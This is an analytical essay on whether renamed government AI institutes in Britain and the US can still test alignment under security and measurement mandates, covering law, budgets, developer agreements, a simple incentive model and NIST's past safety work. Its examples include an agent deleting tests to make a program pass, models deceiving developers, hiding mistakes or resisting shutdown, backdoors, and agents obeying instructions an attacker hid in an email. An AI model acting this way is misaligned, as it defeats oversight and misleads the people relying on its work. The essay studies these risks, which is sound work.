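# Measuring AI Safety Under Security, Reliability and Measurement Mandates

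## The renamed institutes and the terms of the question

AI safety institutes are government offices that test advanced AI systems, mostly large language models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and advise on the risks. Britain and the United States set up the first two in late 2023, and several other governments followed. The British office is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American office is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. It has changed its name twice, most recently to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Neither name includes "safety", and officials now describe the work mainly in terms of security, standards and measurement. Anyone who relies on government testing therefore needs to know whether offices with those tasks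 can still find out if AI systems do what people intend.

### Alignment, evaluation, metrology, mandate

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent (a model that can act on a computer as well as write text) to get a program to pass its tests. One agent might fix the program, while another deletes the tests so that nothing fails. Both arguably meet the literal request, but only the first does what the programmer wanted. Misalignment ranges from minor cases like this to a model that deceives its developer or resists shutdown.

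An evaluation is a scored test of a model under set conditions. It is alignment-relevant if the result bears on alignment, whatever the tester's stated purpose. For example, a security office might check whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email. The office then learns something about whose intentions the agent pursues, even if nobody there uses the word "alignment".

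Metrology is the science of measurement. Metrologists define quantities, calibrate instruments and state how uncertain a result is. Most of this is settled for length and mass, but not for AI. Honesty, for example, has no agreed unit, and two laboratories that test the same model with different settings can get different scores.

A public body's mandate is the set of tasks it has the authority and money to carry out. It can come from a statute, a budget, an executive order or a minister's instruction. One stated purpose of a safety mandate is to prevent harm from AI systems. An office's name is only weak evidence of its mandate, which is one reason to look at what officials said when they changed the names.

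### Safety, security and reliability

A driverless car illustrates the difference between reliability, security and safety. The car is reliable if it always does what its specification requires under the conditions the specification covers. It is secure if nobody can take over the steering or read the data without permission. It is safe if the harm it is likely to do stays within what people are prepared to accept.

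A car can have any of these properties without the others. If its braking specification was written for dry roads and it runs in a city with icy winters, it can brake exactly as specified on every trip and still hit people, even if it is perfectly protected against hackers. A car that pulls over whenever its sensors disagree may be safe but too unreliable for getting to work. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) gives the example of a car that is safe under normal conditions but open to remote hacking.

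*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) takes more exact definitions from the standards of each field. Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international safety standard, something is safe when it carries no intolerable risk. Risk combines the probability and severity of a harm, and what counts as tolerable depends on the current values of society. Computer scientists commonly treat security as the enforcement of a policy, written by the system's owner, that sorts the system's states into authorised and unauthorised ones. Any entry into an unauthorised state is a breach.

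Singhal draws two further contrasts between safety and security. Safety is a property of the whole system, including its users and foreseeable misuse, while security often stops at the boundary of a single component. Safety work can also stop, at least until conditions change, once the remaining risk is one that society tolerates. Security work has no such stopping point when attackers adapt, and the owner must choose when the protection is good enough. Singhal offers these as analytical contrasts and grants that engineers can also build security across a whole system.

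Lin and colleagues instead distinguish safety from security by intent, using safety for unintended harm and security for deliberate attack. They illustrate this with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, lets the recipient detect accidental corruption. It doesn't protect against someone who alters the message on purpose, because that person can also recompute the checksum. Detecting deliberate changes requires a code that depends on a secret key, even though the two problems look alike to the recipient.

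Whether alignment counts as safety or security depends on the definition. Lin and colleagues put misaligned objectives under safety because no attacker is involved. Under Singhal's definition, a model that deceives its developer or undermines its own safeguards has breached security, because it has entered a state that the developer's policy forbids. An office with a security mandate could therefore test for such behaviour within that mandate if its lawyers accept Singhal's definition, but it would have to justify the tests if they prefer the one used by Lin and colleagues.

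That is convenient for officials who want to keep alignment work going, but a security test shows only whether a model stayed within a limit, and whoever set the limit has already decided which risks count. In Singhal's words, a security mechanism "contributes to safety without establishing it". This criticism is mainly of companies that set the thresholds for their own models, and it applies less to a government office that sets its own thresholds. Even so, a government office that reports "no breach" has not shown that the public would accept the remaining risk.

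### Five renamings

| Date | Old name | New name |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | AI Safety Institute (UK) | AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| December 2025 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
| May 2026 | AI Safety Institute Consortium (NIST) | NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium |
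| Autumn 2026 | CAISI | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

The British government gave the fullest explanation for its change of name. Peter Kyle, then the minister responsible for science and technology, told Parliament on 24 February 2025 that the new name better reflected what the team had always worked on. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, placed chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse at the centre of the institute's work, with a new team on criminal misuse to work alongside the Home Office. He said that freedom of speech, bias and discrimination were not central. The central risks all involve people misusing AI, but Kyle also cited the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for the possibility that risks will come "from the models themselves",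 and called the institute critical to dealing with them. This leaves room for alignment research, which the institute does carry out.

The American change in June 2025 had a different tone. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. The center would keep testing commercial systems, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and would seek voluntary agreements with developers. It would also represent the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, a task that has little to do with measurement. Lutnick said nothing comparable to Kyle's passage about the models themselves.

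The international network links the testing offices of nine countries and the European Union. At its launch in San Francisco, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. A year later, after a meeting in San Diego, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and made Britain the coordinator. The UK government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, gives the pace of AI development and "long-term priorities" as reasons, and ties public trust to the adoption of AI. The network's output since then has matched its new name. At a 2026 meeting in Seoul, it completed guidance for outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full capability, according to AISI's *International evaluation best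 practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is not specific to safety, but evaluators need it to test for deception as much as to test arithmetic.

NIST's consortium is a group of outside organisations, more than 280 at its founding, that help the agency develop methods and guidelines. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it and shifted its focus to measurement, innovation and adoption. The topics of its six new task groups include draft standards for testing, the validity of risk assessments, and chemical and biological security, the last of which was restarted from the old consortium. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* state that much of the earlier work will continue. They also give the only sentence members may use to describe the work publicly, which refers to "innovative and secure" development and use of AI, so the agreement does not allow members to write "safe" instead.

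The latest name change reflects a change in vocabulary more than in mandate. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that made "super intelligence", or SI, the government's term for artificial intelligence. By early November the US center had become CAISSI. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) links the new label to worry in Washington and Silicon Valley about a public backlash against AI and data centers.

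AI developers typically use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The order instead applies the official term, SI, to whatever US law already defines as AI, so by October 2026 it included any spam filter that had counted as AI in August. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, which also reports the current definition.

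NIST created its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) nine years ago and last changed it the day after the order. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published in November, is about ordinary uplift, meaning how much better people perform a task with an AI system than without one. The "SI" in the title does not indicate how capable any system is. In December, Giella found that some federal agencies were still writing "AI".

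### Is a safety mandate politically unavailable?

The US federal center has largely lost its safety mandate, though other governments may still give one to a public body. Lutnick defined the center's purpose partly by contrast with the old one, and its budget is a modest $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The administration has not dropped risk altogether. In September 2026 Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and he has commissioned his council of science advisers to report on risks. But neither step makes safety one of the center's tasks.

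The conclusion does not hold outside the federal executive. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them adversarially and report serious incidents, according to Singhal. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and it counts a model's deception of its developer as a critical safety incident if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, as The Paypers reported in November 2026 in *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois went further in July 2026 with the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in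 *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

These laws place duties on companies, so they are better evidence of what legislators will vote for than of what a public laboratory gets to measure. Singhal would also dispute the label "safety", since a law that makes a developer follow its own framework enforces the developer's policy, which is security by the definition above. Still, legislators in several places have recently put safety into statute, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the word has become unusable.

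AISI's account of the Seoul meeting shows that Singapore and Canada took part in the network's 2026 work through offices that still have "safety" in their names. Britain falls between them and the United States, because its institute has "security" in its name but a ministerial statement still mentions risks from the models.

Kyle presented the British renaming as a better description of unchanged priorities, while Singhal treats it as an open shift from safety to security. The statement to Parliament contains support for both readings, so arguing over names will not get much further. The question for each of these bodies is therefore which alignment-relevant evaluations it carries out, how good they are, and who sees the results. It is easier to check whether an office tests models for deceiving their developers, and whether its tests measure what it says they measure, with a stated uncertainty.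 In the American case, the results may increasingly go to officials close to the president. The center has stopped publishing its reports, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

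## How a mandate decides what a laboratory measures

Suppose an evaluator at the US center wants to test whether a new model hides its mistakes from the company training it. The evaluator needs legal authority, money, a purpose that superiors will accept, and access to the model. Congress supplies the authority and the money. The Commerce Secretary and the White House set the purpose, and the developer decides whether to provide the model. Each of them can rule out some tests, but they leave many decisions to the staff.

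### What the law permits

NIST has very broad legal authority. It dates from 1901, and the U.S. Code describes it as a "science, engineering, technology, and measurement laboratory". Its thirteen functions include keeping the national standards of measurement, helping industry make reliable products, and developing methods for testing equipment and systems. None of the thirteen mentions safety. A separate list of 32 permitted activities ends with a catch-all for similar work at the Director's discretion. The evaluator's test would probably fit under methods for testing systems even if Congress had never passed a law on AI.

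Congress has passed two laws that come close to giving NIST a safety mandate. The AI section added to NIST's statute in 2021 separates duties from permissions. NIST "shall" support a framework for reducing the risks of AI systems, standards for trustworthy AI, and standards for testing AI for bias. The Director "may" support measurement research on "safety and robustness", which under the U.S. Code includes verification, validation, security and control. The Director may also build testbeds to study the conditions under which systems fail.

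A 2022 law made part of this a duty. According to the text in PolicyRisk's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Director "shall" support standards and guidelines that promote "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". NIST lists the provision among its congressional mandates. The law governing NIST therefore still refers to "safe" AI, although the center within NIST no longer has "safety" in its name.

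The duty is of limited help to the evaluator because it is only to support standards and guidelines, which doesn't require NIST to test any particular model for any particular fault. It would also be hard to prove that an agency had failed to "support" something. These provisions don't mention the center, so a Secretary can rename or redirect it without asking Congress. The House Science Committee's June 2026 bill, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would amend the underlying AI law. The 2021 section authorised specific sums only up to fiscal year 2025, when the figure was $93.7 million. Congress can still appropriate money after an authorisation lapses, and it did so for 2026.

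### What the money is for

For fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* reports that the explanatory statement accompanying the act set a minimum of $55 million for AI research and measurement science across NIST, and a maximum of $10 million for the center to advance "research, standards, and testing".

*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), which House members sent to the appropriators, appears to treat the $10 million as part of the $55 million. If that is right, at least $45 million was for AI work elsewhere in NIST, where the Secretary's task list for the center doesn't directly apply. A colleague in another NIST laboratory might be able to develop the evaluator's test, though probably without access to unreleased models.

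The explanatory statement isn't a statute, but under the act as printed in the Congressional Record (2026), it has the same effect on the allocation of funds as a statement agreed between the two chambers. Agencies also need approval from the appropriations committees before they move money away from a listed activity. However, the passage on the center doesn't divide the $10 million by subject, so the center's leaders can decide how much goes to cyber tests and how much to anything else. Because the total is fixed and small, a new line of tests is likely to displace an old one.

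*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the administration has asked to raise the center's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal year 2027. (The starting figure is slightly above the $10 million in the explanatory statement.) The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programs overall by about 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The center would use the new money to speed up AI innovation and the adoption of American AI abroad. It would also test for cyber, chemical and biological threats, analyse leading Chinese models and assess the state of AI progress.

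These purposes do not include interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, or control. The House members had named interpretability in their letter as part of the NIST work they wanted funded. The letter is not binding, but it suggests that some legislators would fund the subject if the center asked.

### "Demonstrable risks"

Most of the narrowing in what the center measures comes from the Commerce Secretary's instructions. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives the center the lead on unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security and directs it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

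The words "such as" leave the list open, so staff can propose a fourth field. "Demonstrable" is the bigger obstacle, because the statement doesn't define it. On a loose reading, a risk is demonstrable if a laboratory experiment can show it, so a model lying to its developer during a test would be enough. On a strict reading, the route from the behaviour to serious harm must already be well understood. That would exclude much alignment research, which is largely about preventing outcomes that have not happened yet.

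The strict reading also reverses the usual order of work, in which laboratories measure something to find out whether there is a problem. If the center may study only risks that someone has already demonstrated, companies, universities or other governments have to do the exploratory work, and the center can only confirm it. An evaluator who expects superiors to read the word strictly would do best to repeat someone else's published experiment.

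The statement also assigns the center to look for backdoors, which are hidden ways to trigger or gain access to a system, and for "other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI systems. A method for detecting covert behavior in a Chinese model will often work on an American one too. The staff would need a different justification for running the test on the American model, but they would already have built it.

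Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported in May 2025 that the administration planned to use that name, a few weeks before Lutnick dropped the word "safety". One source had seen an early draft of the press release, which gave the office largely the same responsibilities as before. One person's account of a draft is thin evidence, but it suggests that officials had less trouble agreeing on the office's duties than on its name, and that some of them still found "safety" acceptable at that point.

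### The Action Plan and its section on control

On 23 July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, a list of recommended actions for federal agencies. By a count of the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), from an archive of AI policy documents, sixteen different recommendations name the center. It has the lead on four:

- evaluating American frontier models for national security risks, together with their developers
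- assessing adversaries' AI systems for vulnerabilities, backdoors and foreign influence
- evaluating Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship"
- holding meetings at least twice a year on how to build evaluations

It is one of several participants in the other twelve. It helps write standards for secure data centers, shares information about threats to AI systems, contributes to incident response and helps gather intelligence on foreign AI projects. The office has only $10 million, so an evaluator who wants to pursue their own idea has to compete with all of these tasks for funding.

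The plan also contains the passage in the center's instructions that is most useful for alignment work, under the heading "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". Its premise, which alignment researchers share, is that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". Technologists often "cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", so the behaviour of a given system is hard to predict.

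The justification that follows is military. According to the plan, unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense, national security and other work where a failure could kill people, and breakthroughs would let the United States use AI systems "to their fullest potential" in such fields. The aim is to make AI usable in this work, and preventing harm to the public comes in only indirectly, through the mention of lives at stake. The White House itself kept the research problem but gave a different reason for solving it.

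The first of three recommendations is for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, to lead a program "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness", in collaboration with the center and the National Science Foundation. The second is for the next federal research strategy to make the same subjects a priority. The third is for several agencies, including the center, to coordinate a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for "transparency, effectiveness, use control, and security vulnerabilities".

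LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, expected all three to be useful for the security of frontier AI. The main benefit for evaluators is that they can cite the plan to support their work. For example, a test of whether a model hides its mistakes plausibly falls under control, which the plan names as a national priority.

The plan, however, doesn't define "AI control systems". Safety researchers generally use "control" for measures that keep a model from causing serious harm even if it is trying to, while an engineer might read the phrase as ordinary software for operating machinery. The plan also gives the lead to DARPA, not the center. These actions are recommendations without funding, so citing them helps staff defend a project more than it helps them start one.

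The plan's section on evaluations gives the staff more limited freedom. It describes evaluations as a way to assess "performance and reliability", and recommends that NIST and other science agencies develop the science of measuring AI models. It also recommends that NIST, including the center, publish guidance that federal agencies can use to run their own tests. An evaluator can do a lot of work under that heading on how to tell whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, without raising the question of deception.

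The White House can also use such a plan to work against a statute. The Action Plan directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk framework. The duty to support standards for testing bias remains in law, but an agency can meet a duty to "support" something with very little effort. An agency could neglect safety in the same way, since the law's wording on it is similarly weak. Instructions can also change quickly, as when Trump issued a further executive order affecting the center in June 2026.

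### Agreements with developers, and the TRAINS taskforce

Even with authority, money and an approved purpose, the center cannot compel a company to provide a model for evaluation, so it depends on voluntary agreements. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the center signed the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the new administration's priorities. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* said both partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda of understanding.

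The three new agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, date from May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that the center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The agreements cover tests before and after release, "targeted research", and work in classified settings. NIST's announcement contains no commitment to publish results.

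Developers often give the center versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. This helps when measuring dangerous knowledge, because an evaluator learns little about what a model knows if it refuses every question about pathogens. It is less helpful for alignment, because removing the safeguards can change the behaviour the evaluator wants to study. The results may then not apply to the public version. The evaluator would want to test both versions and ideally see how the model behaved during training. The agreements allow testing after release, so the center can test the public version, but anything beyond that depends on what each company agrees to hand over.

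The center also draws on other agencies through the taskforce on Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Defense Department (including the National Security Agency), the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies. They contribute expertise and equipment, develop tests together and assess risks jointly.

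TRAINS began in November 2024, under President Biden, when the center was still called the AI Safety Institute. It covered nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, so the center had chosen much of its national security focus before it was renamed in 2025. The announcement's list of subjects ends with "and more", so the taskforce could in principle study deception. But its founding members brought knowledge of weapons, networks and disease, and none worked mainly on the behaviour of AI models. They include ten national laboratories that an evaluator could call on for a test of nuclear knowledge, but no comparable partner for a test of hidden mistakes.

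### When does an unrewarded goal still get effort?

This chain of authority doesn't clearly forbid the evaluator's test, but it offers little reward for running it. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) studied this situation in ordinary workplaces, where a worker divides effort among several tasks and the employer can measure some of them better than others. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the scores don't capture. If the tasks compete for the worker's attention, a bigger reward for the measured task draws effort away from the rest, and the employer may do better to pay a flat salary.

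A worker may still do an unrewarded task if they care about it, or if work on the rewarded task makes the unrewarded one easier. A small example with invented numbers shows how these two reasons interact. It is simpler than the 1991 model, which also allows for noisy measurements and for workers who dislike risk.

Let *a* be the staff's effort on the task their mandate names, such as cyber tests, and *s* their effort on a task it doesn't name, such as testing for deception. The reward for each unit of *a* is *b*, which for a public laboratory means things like budget, promotion and the attention of ministers. The staff's own motivation for each unit of *s* is *m*. Effort has a cost:

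cost = *a*²/2 + *s*²/2 − *k*·*a*·*s*, with *k* between −1 and 1

The number *k* describes how work on one of the two tasks affects the other. If *k* is positive, work on one makes the other easier, as when the same software can run both tests. If it is negative, work on one makes the other harder, as when both need the same two engineers in the same week.

The staff choose *a* and *s* to make *b*·*a* + *m*·*s* minus the cost as large as possible. They add effort to each task until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in, which gives two equations:

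*a* = *b* + *k*·*s* and *s* = *m* + *k*·*a*

Substituting the first into the second gives

*s* = (*m* + *k*·*b*)/(1 − *k*²)

or zero if that is negative, since nobody can put in less than no effort.

| Relation between the tasks | *k* | *m* | *b* | Effort on named task (*a*) | Effort on unnamed task (*s*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Overlap, double reward | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
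| Compete | −0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| Compete, double reward | −0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | 2.00 | 0 |

In the rows where the tasks overlap, the staff don't care about deception at all (*m* = 0), but they still put 0.67 units of effort into testing for it because the cyber work makes it easier. Doubling the reward for cyber work doubles that effort. In the rows where the tasks compete, the staff do care about deception and the competition is mild, yet doubling the reward for cyber work cuts their effort on deception testing from 0.21 to zero. In general, when *k* is negative, the staff give up the unnamed task once the reward for cyber work, *b*, reaches *m* divided by the size of *k*, which is 2 here.

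A stronger security mandate helps alignment-relevant work where it overlaps with security testing, and crowds it out where the two compete. An evaluator can make a test more likely to be kept by building it from parts that the cyber team already uses. A test that needs its own equipment and its own days with an unreleased model is most at risk of being dropped, however much the staff believe in it.

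The 2027 budget request can be read as an increase in *b*, because the new money is tied to named tasks. More money could also change *k*. Two engineers have to choose between projects, while a center with two and a half times the budget might be able to give deception its own small team. Holmström and Milgrom similarly recommended giving easily measured tasks to some workers and hard-to-measure tasks to others, so that strong rewards for the first group don't distract the second from its work. The UK institute's published research agenda makes this separation easier by naming alignment as a subject, while the Secretary's list for the US center contains nothing similar.

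### Secrecy, vetoes and other things the model omits

The model counts effort, but effort is useful to the public only if somebody can see the result. Suppose the center tests an AI system for deception in a classified setting and tells only a White House office what it found. The model counts this as a good outcome because *s* is positive. But outside researchers can't check the method, and people deciding whether to rely on the system learn nothing from the test. Secrecy probably also lowers *m* over time, because many researchers want to publish and may leave an office where they can't.

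Political vetoes are a bigger omission. The staff in the model always choose their own *s*, whereas a real superior can cancel the work. The model can represent mild disapproval as a negative *m*. With *k* = 0.5 and *b* = 1, for example, *s* falls to zero once *m* reaches −0.5, so even free-riding on cyber work ends if the staff expect enough trouble for it. But no amount of overlap or motivation can overcome an outright ban.

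A superior can also replace the person who makes the choices. Much of the freedom described above belongs formally to NIST's Director and in practice to whoever runs the center. Axios reported that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was pushed out as head of the center after four days in the spring of 2026, and that Chris Fall took over. This shows how quickly the person with that discretion can change, though not that anyone vetoed a test. Staff who notice such a change may drop a project before anyone asks them to.

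The model also has a single employer, but the center answers to several. Congress funds research, standards and testing in general terms, the Secretary wants national security and American competitiveness, and developers can refuse access. These conflicts can protect a task the mandate doesn't name, since staff who lack support from one superior may find it from another. They can also end the task if each superior can stop it.

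## How measurement bodies did safety work without a safety mandate

NIST and its predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, were officially measurement bodies, but they did a good deal of safety work before any AI institutes existed. Bureau staff helped produce the first American limit on exposure to X-rays and wrote a safety code for power lines. NIST later measured how much more often face recognition software mistakes one person for another in some groups than in others. In all three cases, people who were not safety regulators wanted the work for their own reasons.

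| | Radiation | Electricity | Face recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal task | Standards for measuring X-rays | Electrical standards and testing | Standards and tests for biometrics |
| Sponsor or main user | Radiologists and equipment makers | Mines, utilities and their regulators | Security, border and police agencies |
| Quantity | The roentgen | Voltage, distance, strength of lines | False match rate |
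| Safety result | Tolerance dose (1934) | National Electrical Safety Code (from 1915) | Error ratios between groups (2019) |
| Who made it a rule | Mainly state health departments | State legislatures and utility commissions | Nobody, as a general limit |

### Radiation

In the 1920s doctors treated cancer with X-rays but had no common way to state a dose. Many relied on the erythema dose, the amount that turned a patient's skin red. It depended on the patient, the energy of the X-rays and how the doctor judged the redness, so one hospital's erythema dose could be quite different from another's.

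The erythema dose was even less useful for protecting staff, because a protective limit has to be far below the level that causes visible injury. In 1925 the physicist Arthur Mutscheller proposed a limit of a hundredth of an erythema dose in 30 days, which is too little to leave a mark. But before a common unit existed, no hospital could measure that amount with an instrument and compare the result with another hospital's, so nobody could have enforced the limit consistently.

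An international congress of radiologists adopted the roentgen as the unit for measuring X-rays in Stockholm in 1928. One roentgen is the amount of X-rays that releases a fixed electric charge in a cubic centimetre of air under standard conditions. The same congress adopted proposals on protection, which the Bureau of Standards printed in *X-Ray and Radium Protection* in January 1929, alongside the section of the National Electrical Code on X-ray apparatus. The proposals covered working hours, holidays and the thickness of lead screens, but did not yet include a maximum dose.

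Lauriston Taylor, a young physicist who joined the bureau in 1927, built the American standard for the unit. It was an ionisation chamber, which collects the charge that X-rays release in a known volume of air. *Lauriston Sale Taylor*, in Physics Today, reports that the chamber was accurate to about 1% and that the present national standard for X-rays of that energy evolved from it. Manufacturers could now calibrate their meters against one reference. Radiologists needed these meters to treat patients, and the same kind of instrument could measure how much radiation reached the person working the machine.

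Once there was a unit, Mutscheller's proposed limit of a hundredth of an erythema dose over 30 days could be expressed as a number. If an erythema dose is about 600 roentgens, the limit is 6 roentgens over 30 days, or 0.2 roentgens a day. In 1934 the American committee on X-ray and radium protection recommended half of that, 0.1 roentgens a day, as the tolerance dose, the amount it believed a healthy worker could take without harm. The biology behind the number was weak. Over 250 working days it adds up to 25 roentgens, roughly five times what American regulators allow radiation workers today. But because the unit was sound, later committees could lower the limit without starting again.

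The committee, not the bureau itself, set the tolerance dose. According to a preface published by the U.S. Department of Commerce, an international safety committee suggested creating it to write one set of recommendations for the United States. The president of each radiological society appointed a physicist and a radiologist, X-ray manufacturers elected two members, and the Medical Association had one. Taylor represented the bureau and the international committee. The manufacturers therefore helped write the recommendations for their own equipment, but they were in the minority.

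The National Bureau of Standards printed and sold the committee's handbooks, including *X-Ray Protection* (1936), which replaced an earlier edition and cost five cents. State health departments later based most of their radiation codes on the committee's recommendations. Some recommendations were awkward as law, because a minimum level of beam filtering that suited most diagnostic X-rays did not necessarily suit every examination.

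The committee became independent slowly. Physics Today dates its founding to 1928, though other accounts give 1929, the year Taylor became chairman. Taylor kept the post for 48 years and worked for the bureau during most of the first 35, so for decades the person responsible for the measurements also chaired the body that set the limits. The outside members and their societies gave the committee a standing of its own, but it was not fully separate from the bureau until 1964, when Congress chartered it as the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, a private non-profit body. The bureau's official history, Taylor's *X-Ray Measurements and Protection 1913-1964* (1981), ends in that year.

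### Electricity

The Bureau of Standards took up electrical safety by invitation. In March 1909 the American Mining Congress asked for help in standardising electrical practice in mines, according to letters the bureau printed. The proposed committee had two seats each for manufacturers, labour organisations and mine operators, and one for an electrical engineer. In its reply, the bureau put forward Edward Rosa, the head of its electrical division, and offered the committee its services.

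Five years later the bureau was publishing rules under its own name. The Bureau of Standards' *Safety Rules to Be Observed in the Operation and Maintenance* (1914) opens with duties for employers, covering such things as copies of the rules, a diagram of the organisation and a list of emergency addresses, none of which require electrical measurement. The bureau's *Safety Rules to Be Observed in the Operation of Electrical Equipment* (May 1915) reissued these rules as Part 4 of a proposed national code.

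The Bureau of Standards claimed very little authority for its electrical safety code, and a company that ignored the 1915 or 1916 edition broke no federal law. The cover of the *Proposed National Electrical Safety Code* (1915) carries the words "submitted for discussion and criticism" and, below them, "not for adoption". The bureau offered the next edition, the *National Electrical Safety Code* (1916), for "examination, trial, and constructive criticism".

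The code became binding on utilities when states, which already had power over them, adopted it. A state that wanted rules for power lines could adopt the finished text instead of writing its own. A companion guide from the Bureau of Standards had sections on why the code was needed, for the utility commissioners, city officials and legislators who would decide on adoption, and other sections for the inspectors and contractors who would apply it.

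Almost every state now adopts the code in whole or in part, according to Electric Energy Online, a trade magazine. Some adopt only the rules on construction and maintenance. The weakness of a voluntary code is that its writers cannot stop a legislature from leaving out the chapter that protects workers.

The bureau also gave up control gradually. In 1921 the National Fire Protection Association reported that it had agreed to sponsor an electrical fire and safety code jointly with the bureau, under a national standards committee (reprinted in Schulte, *Fire Protection History-Part 165*). The bureau was still publishing parts of the fourth edition in 1926, including its *Safety Rules for the Installation and Maintenance of Electric Utilization Equipment*. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, took over the code in the early 1970s.

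Measurement explains less of this case than of the radiation case. Rules on clearances and insulation depend on agreed units such as volts and feet, which the bureau maintained, but much of the code was engineering judgement about how to organise dangerous work. The bureau could offer that judgement because industry had asked for help, the bureau's engineers knew the subject, and it left adoption to others. It even put "safety" in the titles, apparently without needing the word in its list of functions.

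### Face recognition

NIST has worked on biometrics, the identification of people by physical features, since the 1960s. Charles Romine, then the director of its information technology laboratory, told Congress in February 2020 that NIST's mission is to promote American innovation and competitiveness through measurement and standards (Romine 2020, *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT)*). Its face recognition tests, which began in 2000, help the government decide where and how best to use the technology, so its mandate, if anything, favors deployment.

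The users were mostly security agencies. The State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI supplied photographs for the tests. NIST also advised the border agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), on image quality, traveller demographics and the best settings for its matching system. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021) thank three parts of Homeland Security, including CBP, for their "support and collaboration".

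#### The false match rate

Face recognition software compares two photographs and gives a similarity score. The operator chooses a threshold, and the system declares a match if the score reaches it. A false match occurs when photographs of two different people reach the threshold. Engineers call a comparison of two different people an impostor comparison, so for a threshold *T*:

false match rate = impostor comparisons scoring *T* or more ÷ all impostor comparisons

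The opposite error, a false non-match, occurs when two photographs of the same person score below the threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. Most operators use one threshold for everybody, so differences between groups matter.

Suppose that at one threshold the false match rate is 1 in 10,000 for group A and 1 in 1,000 for group B. In a million impostor attempts against each group, the system wrongly accepts 100 for A and 1,000 for B. If a tester pools the two groups equally, the combined rate is 550 per million, or about 1 in 1,800, which doesn't show the tenfold difference. The operator can raise the threshold until B's rate falls to 1 in 10,000, but the system will then reject more genuine users from both groups.

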